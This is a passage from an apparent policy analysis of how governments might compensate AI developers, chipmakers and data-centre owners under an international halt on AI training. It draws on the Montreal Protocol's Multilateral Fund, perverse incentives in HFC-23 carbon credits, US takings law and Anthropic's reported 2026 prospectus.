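The cut-off dates for HFC capacity are 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for a smaller group. The parties settled both dates in 2016, so owners had more than three years to add eligible capacity in the first group and more than seven in the second. The fund could afford this because coolant factories are cheap. If an AI agreement announced a cut-off date three years ahead, developers would have a strong reason to start as many large projects as they could before that date.

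A 14-member Executive Committee decides on individual plans, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for the rest. In 2025 China held one of the developing-country seats and the United States one of the others. Neither group has a majority, so donors can't impose a narrow reading of the list of eligible costs and recipients can't approve funding on their own. The total budget is set separately by all member states. Every three years they negotiate a figure after a task force of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimates how much developing countries will need. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) raises the option of a four-year cycle from 2030, mainly to save on meetings.

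### Paying producers to close

Closing a chemical plant is harder to price than converting a refrigerator factory, because the owner loses a business. The fund nevertheless bought out production, and China and India accounted for 89% of the tonnage approved for elimination. Tieszen quotes figures from the fund's secretariat that put China's share at 142,565 of the 195,013 tons and India's at 31,004.

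When consumption is included, China accounted for 59% of the approved tonnage but received about a third of the money. The fund prioritised efficiency over equal shares, and closing a few large plants probably costs less per ton than converting thousands of small workshops. China still gained from its size, because no other country had as many tons it could be paid to phase out.

For HFCs, the committee has agreed that producers can claim lost profit when they close a plant or reduce its output, along with compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling. Lost profit is hard to estimate, as a hypothetical plant shows. Suppose it makes 10,000 tonnes a year at a profit of $400 a tonne, or $4 million a year, and the treaty would let it run at full output for four more years. If it closes now, the owner loses $16 million, before any discount for receiving the money early. But if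 the treaty would have halved its output for the last two of those years, the loss is $12 million. The owner might reply that prices would rise as other plants closed. At a profit of $600 a tonne, the loss under the second timetable would be $18 million.

All three figures are for the same plant. The estimate depends on what the law would otherwise have allowed and on prices in a market that the treaty is shrinking. Past sales and known costs limit disputes over the estimate for an existing plant, but a model that nobody has trained has no such records.

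The fund spreads payment over several years. To get the next instalment under an HFC plan, a government must report what it did with the last one and submit a work plan for the following period. The agencies that prepare plans for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of coolants, hold back 10% of the money for repair and servicing until the final year. The fund also pays for checks on the national consumption figures.

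Once a country has a plan to eliminate HCFCs completely, a change to the agreement can alter its targets but not its funding. A country that misses its obligations can lose the right to trade in HCFCs as well as its next instalment. The parties first used that trade penalty in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members. North Korea had earlier been among the fund's larger recipients.

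Plant closures need little money at present. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) includes $23.54 million for one plan in 2027–2029, the third stage of China's HCFC closures. It expects China and India to need no investment money for HFC plants in that period, because both already produce far less than their limits allow. A baseline set well above actual output makes a treaty's first stage cheap, but that stage also changes little.

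### Eight years of argument over HFCs

In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the treaty to HFCs. They set the cut-off dates and agreed on the broad categories of cost in a decision adopted with the amendment, and asked the Executive Committee to produce detailed guidelines within two years.

The committee began its discussions in 2017 and reached agreement in December 2024, about six years late. In May 2025 it decided the formula for each country's starting point, which determines how many tonnes a country can claim for. When it reported in August 2025, it had still not decided how to count reductions in the repair and servicing of equipment in the larger countries. It plans to review the payment levels for servicing in 2028.

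The terms for paying producers are the least settled. The list of eligible costs includes categories for producers, but the committee will consider compensation case by case after governments have officially reported their HFC production. Several other industries, including refrigerated transport, also have no fixed cap.

Almost all parties met their first targets despite the delay, and HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, more than a year before the guidelines existed. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The committee had agreed rules for servicing in 2023, ahead of the rest, and these covered much of what small countries needed.

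But the Kigali Amendment required very little in its early years. Most developing countries have until 2029 to cut their HFC use by 10%, and ten others, including India, need only stop increasing theirs by 2028. Governments could therefore start on the easy steps while their negotiators were still arguing over the expensive ones. Under a halt to AI training, the full obligation would apply from the first day.

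### The 2027–2029 budget

In May 2026 TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1,282 million and $1,755 million for the next three years. The total consists of $451–573 million to finish eliminating HCFCs, $702–1,053 million for HFCs, and $129 million for national ozone offices and for running the fund and its agencies.

Over half of the gap between the lowest and highest totals comes from the choice of payment schedule. TEAP worked out what HFC cuts would cost over nine years and offered two schedules for paying. The table gives figures in millions of dollars, using TEAP's lower cost assumptions.

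| Period | Schedule A (earlier payment) | Schedule B (later payment) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 970 | 702 |
| 2030–2032 | 877 | 1,050 |
| 2033–2035 | 487 | 583 |
| Nine years | 2,334 | 2,335 |

The experts disagreed only about when to pay, but a government that quoted just the first row could claim that they disagreed by $268 million about the cost of compliance.

Other assumptions did affect the total. TEAP raised it by counting reductions from each country's baseline, as its instructions required, rather than from current use. It also raised it by assuming that the 19 developing countries that had not accepted the Kigali Amendment would do so by 2029, which it later admitted was optimistic. It lowered the total by deducting 15% from factory costs, because the fund does not pay for foreign ownership, and by leaving out the cost of project management units. TEAP thought reversing those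 last two choices could raise its estimate by about 15%.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how governments debated these assumptions in Bangkok. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption. The United States called the scenarios "maximalist" and, with Australia, argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates had left a large unspent balance. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that the budget should match the needs TEAP had identified. Small island states pointed out that they had to train technicians and run an office however little gas they used.

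allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported from the talks in Kigali that TEAP's range had come down slightly by November, to between $1,230 million and $1,692 million. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a budget similar to the $965 million agreed for 2024–2026.

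The parties settled on $695 million in the early hours of 7 November. The Ozone Secretariat says $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. The total is 57% of TEAP's latest low estimate and 41% of its high one. Governments had approved at least $400 million in new money for every three-year period from 1994 to 2026, so the new contributions are the smallest since the interim fund, even before inflation. The Secretariat calls the result adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect the needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

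Whether donors were right to cut the budget depends mostly on why so much money was left over. If countries had asked for less than they were entitled to because the estimates were inflated, the cut was sensible. If plans were slow because the cost guidelines arrived so late, the leftover money is a poor measure of need, and applications may now increase as the budget shrinks. The late guidelines probably explain some of the balance. Either way, the list of eligible costs did not commit donors to any particular sum. A developer or state relying on a similar list would know which costs it could claim, but not whether the fund would have enough money to pay them.

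### Applying the rules to AI

The fund's list is a useful model for some of the losses a halt would cause. The table pairs the list's main categories with their nearest equivalents under a halt.

| Cost the fund recognises | Nearest equivalent in a halt | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Converting or replacing equipment | Moving chips to monitored data centres, or replacing training chips with inference-only ones | Invoices, chip registers |
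| Premature retirement or enforced idleness | Training chips that owners must withdraw before they wear out | Purchase dates and prices |
| Lost profit from a closed plant | A chipmaker's profit on a training chip that it can no longer sell | Past sales and margins |
| Retraining and displaced workers | Research staff whose subject has become illegal | Payroll records |
| No equivalent | Profit from a model nobody has trained, or a state's lost lead | None |

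A cap per chip could serve the same purpose as the cap per kilogram. If the parties allowed up to $500 to move each chip, an illustrative figure, the owner of 100,000 chips could claim at most $50 million and would have to show receipts.

Factories could switch coolants and keep selling refrigerators, and Tieszen notes that some participating companies profited from the projects. A data centre owner could similarly switch to inference, and under the fund's principles the income from serving customers would count as a saving and reduce the payment. Developers have no such substitute for a more capable model, since the halt is meant to stop anyone from making one.

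A kilogram of a given HFC is the same in every country, and governments report how much they make and use. Chips are countable too, and an inspection system would have to register them anyway. A developer's spending on an unfinished training run is harder to verify, because it is recorded in the developer's own accounts, along with salaries and shared equipment that it could allocate in several ways. Even chemicals have sometimes been hard to count. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another coolant, still don't match atmospheric measurements.

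Everything pledged to the fund in 35 years would pay to train roughly two to five frontier models at the costs that *Sovereign by necessity?* reports for late 2027. Anthropic's reported valuation is nearly two hundred times that total. Donors could accept an open-ended promise to meet agreed costs partly because they could afford the worst case. Finance ministries would want a ceiling on a similar promise to AI developers, and any ceiling they would accept is likely to leave most of the developers' expected profit uncompensated.

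**Donors and claimants.** The Montreal fund used money from rich countries to pay poor ones. Rich countries received nothing, though they also had large chemical industries and were the first to stop making the banned chemicals. In AI, the country with the most to lose, the United States, is among the richest. If an AI fund copied these rules, the United States would be its largest contributor, but US developers could not claim. The fund's designers would also have to decide whether China is a donor or a recipient. China has been the Montreal fund's largest recipient, but it is now the second power in AI, and in the two-state example it would be paying.

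The model suits the other states better. A middle-sized country that gives up a national training programme, or moves a few thousand chips into a monitored centre, resembles a country converting its refrigerator factories. American companies own data centres in many countries, and if an AI fund adopted the Montreal fund's rule on foreign ownership, those companies would have to seek payment from their own government.

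The fund pays once to convert a factory and covers its higher running costs only for a transition period. A halt imposes a new loss every year it lasts, and in Gan's model the payment needed to sustain the agreement rises with time. Applying the fund's limit on running costs to a halt would therefore end payments while the amount needed was still rising. The Kigali guidelines also took more than five times as long to negotiate as a pause stays worthwhile in Gan's model. In a halt that short, a cost left for the committee to define later might never be paid.

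The fund's fixed sums and caps work for countries with small or medium consumption and for ordinary factories, but its committee still bargains individually over servicing in the largest countries and over the closure of HFC plants. This does the fund little harm because it has more than a hundred smaller recipients whose claims follow a formula. The losses from an AI halt would fall mainly on a few developers, chipmakers and data-centre owners in two countries, so an AI fund that decided its largest claims case by case would leave most of the money to later bargaining.

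## Measuring the loss without rewarding more training

A pre-agreed formula can cover the largest claims only if it measures a developer's loss in a way outsiders can check. It also has to avoid paying developers more for training more, because promising to do so would speed up the training the halt is meant to stop.

Suppose a developer owns a $12 billion cluster of AI chips that is a year old, should last four years, and spends 60% of its time on training. Spread evenly over four years, the cluster costs $3 billion a year, of which $1.8 billion goes on training. A halt leaves the training capacity idle. If the owner can re-let half of it to companies that run existing models, at a rent that covers its cost, the owner loses $0.9 billion a year, or $1.8 billion over a two-year halt.

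Suppose the company that owns the cluster was worth $500 billion and its shares fall by 30% because of the halt. Its shareholders have lost $150 billion, 83 times the loss on the cluster. Even if the company owned ten such clusters, they would account for only $18 billion of the fall, and most of the rest would be lost expected profit.

### Four ways to measure the loss

| Measure | Records it needs | Who can check them | How a developer can inflate it |
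|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered spending on chips and contracts | Invoices, chip ages, usage logs, contract terms, rent received | Auditors, suppliers, chip inspectors | Claim a short chip life, label other work as training, give up rights to cancel |
| Forgone profit | Past margins, forecasts for a model that doesn't exist | Auditors for the margins, nobody for the forecasts | Forecast optimistically, use a good quarter as the baseline |
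| Fall in market value | Share prices before and after | Anyone, if the company is listed | Talk the price up before the halt, pick a high starting date |
| Cost of the cancelled run | Chip hours, cost per hour, start date, payroll | Inspectors with access to chip logs | Start a run just before the halt, load general research costs onto it |

**Chips and contracts.** Estimates of a developer's commitments can differ widely, as they did for Anthropic, which filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 ahead of its share listing and redacted its own total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the named deals for computing power and gets $782–807 billion, running to 2036. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that a similar estimate by MarketWatch mixes fixed commitments with spending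 that may never happen. It also cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, of at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that, or about $414 billion, or would owe it regardless of use.

A developer's loss on a chip rental contract depends on when it can cancel as well as on the total price. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, into 2029, and Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a halt began in April 2027 and Anthropic gave notice at once, it would owe about $9 billion more. If the contract ran to its end, it would owe at least $65 billion. A developer in this position could add more than $55 billion to its claim by giving up its right to cancel, without renting any more chips. A formula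 can prevent this by assuming that the developer cancels each contract on the earliest date allowed by the terms in force when the parties agreed on the formula.

Invoices also need closer scrutiny when the buyer and seller have other ties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If a fund repaid a developer's contracts in full, a supplier that owned part of the developer would gain from a high price, and only the fund would pay for it.

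**Forgone profit.** Unlike spending on chips, this measure includes the next model. Someone has to estimate what that model would have earned and subtract the cost of making and running it. Past profit is the natural starting point, but it depends heavily on the period and the definition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, though it made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. If the choice were left open, a developer would multiply the second-quarter profit by four, while a fund would use the net loss and pay nothing.

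The net loss is the worst measure. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of it came mainly from the rise in Anthropic's own valuation, which increased the value of loans that investors could convert into shares. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. While such loans are outstanding, the same rules would treat a fall in valuation as a gain, so a halt that cut a company's value by a third could improve its reported profit.

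A halt also saves developers money. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the half-year Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving customers, who paid it $16.29 billion. A developer that could no longer train would cut some of its research spending as soon as its contracts allowed, and its profits might well rise for a year or so. The loss would come later, when customers would otherwise have started paying for a better model, and its size is a matter of opinion.

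**Market value.** A share price has the advantage that the developer does not set it, but it moves for many reasons. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That fall of about 35% in eleven days, with no halt, is larger than the 30% in the example.

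On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, and its shares rose 15.9% by the close, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is worth nearly $200 billion, but it does not show that investors welcome delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy. A six-week delay at one company is also much smaller than a halt for everyone.

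Investors' expectations also distort the measure. Suppose the $500 billion company would be worth $350 billion under a halt. If investors already think a halt has an even chance of happening, they value the company at $425 billion, and its value falls by only $75 billion on the day governments activate the halt. A formula that compared prices just before and just after would miss half of the $150 billion loss.

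A promise to repay the observed fall in share value in full also makes that fall smaller. Investors add the expected payment to the $350 billion the shares would otherwise be worth, so the shares drop less and the formula pays less. The only consistent result is a market value of $425 billion and a payment of $75 billion, which covers half of the shareholders' loss.

Many developers have no share price. OpenAI, for example, has put off its listing until next year. At a large company such as Google, a fall in the share price would reflect advertising as well as AI.

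On the example cluster, a cancelled run that had used the whole training share for three months would have cost $450 million in chip time. That money covers months before the halt and the $1.8 billion covers months after it, so a fund could pay both without double counting. Inspectors could check the chip time using logs that a halt would require anyway. A developer would also want to include salaries and the failed experiments that preceded the run, but those would be harder to check.

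Paying for cancelled runs also reduces the financial risk of starting one. A developer that expects a halt in March has a reason to begin training in February. The fund will cover the cost of the run if the halt comes, and the developer will have a head start if it doesn't.

Spending on chips and contracts, plus the documented chip time of an interrupted run, is the only basis for compensation here that outsiders could realistically get the records to check. It leaves out nearly everything shareholders would lose.

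### How long chips last and who would rent them

The $1.8 billion depends on the chips lasting four years and on tenants for half the idle capacity. Both are open to argument.

Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while the companies that own them spread the cost over five to six. Part of his evidence is thin, including one unnamed Google engineer's assessment that chips in normal AI use survive one or two years, three at most, and he invites corrections. His argument that chips quickly become obsolete is stronger. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as its older H100, so an owner of H100s struggles to compete even if the chips still work. Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, agree that owners have to replace chips every few years to keep their costs competitive.

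The table recalculates the two-year claim for a one-year-old $12 billion cluster, in billions of dollars.

| Total chip life | Nothing re-let | Half re-let | Three-quarters re-let |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 years | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 years | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The claim is largest if the chip's life is set at three years. A shorter life makes each year more expensive, but a two-year chip would have worn out halfway through the halt, so the fund owes nothing for the second year. A developer that reports a six-year life to its shareholders to make its profits look better would have a strong incentive to tell the fund that the true life is three years. The fund can hold it to the figure in its last accounts before the agreement, which halves the claim in this example.

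The loss also depends on why chips lose their value. If heat and electrical stress wear them out, an idle chip keeps most of its life and can work after the halt, so the halt only delays part of the owner's income. If newer designs make them obsolete, they lose value even when idle, and a halt that limits the size of training runs leaves chipmakers free to keep improving their products.

For tenants, half looks low if one developer acts alone. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and it sometimes pays more for extra capacity at short notice. It runs its computing power as one shared pool, so it could probably switch much of its research capacity to serving customers without new equipment.

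But a halt would release every developer's training capacity at once. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic would serve customers with 2.25 times as much computing as it does now if it gave them half of what it uses for training, research and internal work, and about 3.5 times as much if it gave them all of it. thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which he calls disappointing. If demand for computing grew at the same pace, customers would absorb the first half in a little over six months.

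They would probably not go on buying at that pace, since until now they have been offered a better model every few months. There are also signs of thrift. Lichtenberg and Kumar mention that Microsoft cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Lichtenberg and Kumar also fear that loan defaults could flood the market with older chips and lower their value. The capacity freed by a halt could lower rents in the same way.

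In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, before fees to partners and marketing. If the re-let half of the example cluster brought in only $2 for each dollar of its cost, it would also pay for the idle half, and the hardware claim would be zero. The price of the extra capacity could therefore fall by about 70% from Anthropic's average before a fund owed anything. But existing customers would want the lower price too, and the developer would lose far more on them than on idle chips. A drafter has to decide whether to count that loss, because a developer in serious trouble might have no claim on the hardware measure alone.

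A developer also has little reason to look for tenants if each dollar of rent reduces its compensation by a dollar. The formula can instead deduct the rent on a standard share of its chips, such as half, however many it re-lets. A developer that re-lets three-quarters then keeps the extra rent, while one that leaves its chips idle still has the standard amount deducted.

### Why a promise of payment encourages building

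Economists have studied this problem for land. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) models an owner who decides how much to build on a plot that the government may later take for a road or a dam. If the government promises the market value of whatever stands there, the owner ignores the risk and builds too much. If it instead pays a fixed sum, including zero, regardless of what the owner builds, the owner weighs the risk properly.

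The same thing happens with a second cluster that would cost $12 billion. Suppose it would bring in $12.4 billion over its life, or $10.6 billion if a two-year halt interrupted it. At even odds of a halt, the expected income is $11.5 billion, so a sensible developer doesn't build it. If governments promise to repay the $1.8 billion, the developer receives $12.4 billion either way and goes ahead. The developer expects to make $0.4 billion and the fund expects to pay $0.9 billion, for a project that loses money once the risk of a halt is counted. If the chance of a halt is below about 22%, the cluster is worth building without any promise, and the payment is a windfall.

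Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extends the argument to changes in the law generally. Investors already bear the risk that a competitor or a change in taste will ruin a project, and he sees little reason for governments to treat the risk of a new law differently. Investors who bear that risk have a reason to plan for it, and they can spread it by diversifying or buying insurance. A developer could also negotiate a clause that releases it from a chip contract if a halt begins. The exit rights that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic's contracts mostly concern default, breach and late delivery. Suppliers would charge for a halt clause, but the risk would at least fall on a party that had agreed to carry it.

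One reason to pay anyway is that a government may take land too readily if it ignores the costs to private owners, as Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro recognise, and an obligation to pay corrects this. In a halt, though, the obligation could also do harm, because a finance ministry that will owe billions on activation has a reason to postpone it. Another reason to pay is that companies expecting no compensation will lobby against the agreement, and neither model accounts for a halt that fails because developers blocked it.

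The distortion is probably worse for AI than for land. More training clusters could make AI dangerous sooner, which would bring the halt forward and raise its cost, whereas a bigger house doesn't make a new road more necessary. This favours payments that don't depend on what the developer does after it learns of the formula.

### The plants that made more HFC-23

One test of this was the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-trading scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. Factories that made the coolant HCFC-22 earned credits for burning HFC-23, a waste gas from the process. The rules counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the credits were worth far more than it cost to burn the gas.

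A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and 1.5% as much HFC-23 as waste, earns 1.755 million credits for burning the 150 tonnes of HFC-23. If its managers let the waste rate rise to 3%, it earns twice as many. At an illustrative €10 a credit, the extra waste is worth about €17.6 million a year.

The scheme's designers saw this risk, so they tied credits to a plant's historical output and capped the waste rate they would credit at 3%. *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) examined the monitoring data that plants had to report and found that some generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits and more once they could again. Waste rates vary for technical reasons, but there is no technical reason for them to depend on whether a plant can claim credits.

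Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, found that under a parallel scheme, every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another strong greenhouse gas, generated unprecedented amounts of waste gas once it could earn credits for the additional gas. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

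A developer controls its training share much as those managers controlled the waste rate. If the formula in the cluster example used the share recorded in the last year before a halt, raising it from 60% to 90% would lift the claim from $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion. The developer might only have to reclassify some research, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power. Buying chips is a much more expensive way to raise a claim, since $12 billion of chips would add only $1.8 billion. The training share is therefore the part of the formula most open to abuse.

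Using one standard share for every developer removes the temptation to inflate training's share of spending. Tom's Hardware's figures for Anthropic imply that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of its computing spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Internal use would mostly continue during a halt, so a standard of 50% to 60% might be fair. It would overpay companies that mainly serve customers, but that could be tolerable because those companies would find it easiest to keep operating.

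### Cut-off dates, caps and partial payment

If the developer in the example buys a second $12 billion cluster while governments are negotiating, its claim doubles. The table shows the claim under different rules, in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Claim with one cluster | Claim with two | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment, no cut-off date | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Cut-off date before the second purchase | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
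| Cap of $2 billion per developer | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Half payment | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Half payment and cut-off date | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the cut-off date entirely removes the reward for more training. A cap works well against a developer already near it, but a smaller rival could still quadruple a $0.5 billion claim before reaching the limit. Unlike a cut-off date, a cap also gives finance ministries the ceiling they would want.

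Paying half the loss reduces the reward for more training but doesn't remove it. In the example of the unprofitable cluster, it raises expected income from $11.5 billion to $11.95 billion, just under the $12 billion cost, so the developer doesn't build. The developer would build if the payment exceeded about 56% of the loss, though this threshold would differ for a more profitable cluster. Half payment also leaves a developer that is certain a halt will come with a $0.9 billion loss on the cluster it already owns, which may be enough to make it oppose the agreement.

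The cutoff date has to fall early. The Multilateral Fund gave coolant makers years of notice, but AI developers can commit money very quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments between the end of June and its October filing, or roughly $2 billion a day. A drafter would be wise to use a date that has already passed when the text becomes public, such as the day governments announced talks. Companies that invested between that day and publication would call this unfair, though they would have known a halt was under discussion.

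For contracts, the drafters must also say whether signature or delivery has to come before the date. Some of Anthropic's capacity arrives between 2028 and 2031. If signature is enough, a fund could owe money for chips that haven't been made, but if delivery is required, a developer could receive nothing for payments it can't cancel. One compromise would accept contracts signed before the date but count only the payments the developer would still owe if it cancelled as early as possible, minus what the capacity can earn from customers.

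Claims under a cut-off date also run out as the hardware ages, a problem that hardly arose under the chemical rules. If only chips bought before January 2027 count and chips last four years, all claims end by January 2031, and a standby agreement that governments activated in 2032 would pay nothing for hardware. If the parties want the promise to last longer, they can let replacement chips qualify in place of the old ones. The allowance for replacements would have to be in dollars, because a new $12 billion cluster does far more computing than the one it replaces, and an allowance in chips or computing power would lead to arguments about how to convert one generation into another.

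### Developers that slowed down early

Basing compensation on recent training penalises developers that slow down before a halt. Suppose two developers have identical clusters, and one cut its training share from 60% to 30% in the year before the halt while the other stayed at 60%. If the fund uses that year's figures, the first receives $0.9 billion and the second $1.8 billion. Developers that knew the rule would put off slowing down until the agreement had been signed.

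Anthropic is a current example of a developer delaying training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. According to a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Scripps News adds that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new advanced models.

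If a halt had begun on 15 December, Anthropic would have had no pretraining run on that model to claim for. A rival that had started training on the example cluster in early November could have claimed about $210 million for six weeks of training time.

To correct for this, a fund might credit developers for runs they postponed, but it would need to know that the postponements were real. TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. TechTrenches concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips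 to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an insider would expose a sham. thezvi concluded from a close reading of the same prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators.

Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could record each planned run when the developer schedules it, along with the chips reserved for it, which would provide evidence if the run were later delayed. Developers can easily exaggerate their plans, so a fund should give credit only for chips that the developer had set aside.

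Measuring training over a fixed period before anyone slowed down avoids the question of intent. The choice of period matters a lot, however, because developers grow so fast. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so moving the baseline back by a year would cut its claim by almost three-quarters. Leaving the baseline in late 2026 would cut the claim by less than a quarter, even if Anthropic had stopped training completely for six of the 26 weeks.

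The standard training share deals with most of this. If a formula multiplies the chips a developer held on the cut-off date by the same share for everyone, the developer that cut its training to 30% receives the same $1.8 billion as its rival. Because it has already found other uses for some of its chips, it comes out slightly ahead, a modest reward for cutting back early. The formula still gives nothing to a developer that held back by not buying a cluster. There is no record of such a decision, and a fund that paid for it would receive claims from every company that had ever considered building one.

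Early stoppers could also lose customers if a halt froze the market while they were behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that finished its model just before the halt would have the better product until the halt ended, possibly for years. A fund could add a fixed supplement for each month of delay that evaluators had confirmed. At the example cluster's rate, a month of training time costs $150 million, which is probably far less than the sales a developer would lose by offering an older model throughout a two-year halt.

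## Paying developers: property law, investment treaties and buyouts

If governments began a halt without agreeing on compensation, developers would have to rely on existing property protections. In the United States, where the largest claims would arise, they could expect the full price of any chips the government seized, but probably little or nothing for a ban on training. Some foreign investors could bring claims under investment treaties, and Chinese developers would depend on what the Chinese government chose to offer.

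### Seizing chips and banning training

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". When the government takes possession of property, American courts require it to pay, however good its reasons are. They are much more lenient when it only limits how owners may use their property.

The strict rule covers goods as well as land. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop (47% one year and 30% the next) to keep the market stable. The Horne family refused, and officials fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court ruled that the government must pay for raisins it takes, just as it pays for land, even though growers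 kept a right to any profit left from the sale. Compensation is normally the market value at the time of the taking.

AI chips are goods too, so if the government took ownership of the one-year-old $12 billion cluster from the earlier example, it would owe what a buyer would have paid, perhaps $9 billion if the chips lose value evenly over four years. The halt itself would lower that price, but American courts generally ignore a fall in value that the government's own project caused. A milder demand might also count as a taking. For example, a halt agreement might require developers to give the government 30% of their computing time for safety research, free. This would closely resemble the raisin programme, though a court might see computing time as a service and treat the demand more leniently.

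Calling a seizure something else probably wouldn't stop it from being a taking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the major AI companies through a "one-time 50 percent tax" is an obvious taking, whatever it is called. He treats limits on dangerous uses of AI differently and sees legitimate arguments for some of them.

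Most halt proposals avoid seizure. According to the notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The closest American precedent for a ban on training is the wartime closure of gold mines. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their machinery and skilled workers could go to copper and other scarce metals. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The board exempted small mines and lifted the order in June 1945.

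The mine owners began asking Congress for help in 1943, but several bills to compensate them failed, as did the first lawsuit, in 1950. Six companies won in a lower court in 1956, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), almost sixteen years after the restriction began. The Court reasoned that the government had neither occupied the mines nor wanted the gold, that the restriction was temporary, and that an owner who loses the most profitable use of a property isn't automatically entitled to payment. It ruled this way even though few miners had moved to other metals. The owners received nothing. The government had estimated its possible liability at $30–60 million.

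The U.S. Supreme Court did find a taking when the government seized a coal mine in 1943 to avert a national strike, although the government ran the mine only for a time. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected in the gold case that compensation shouldn't depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the site. He had a point, since a closed mine earns its owner no more than a seized one. But courts still distinguish between the two, so a government that orders developers to stop training takes a much smaller legal risk than one that takes over their data centres.

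### How a court would weigh a ban

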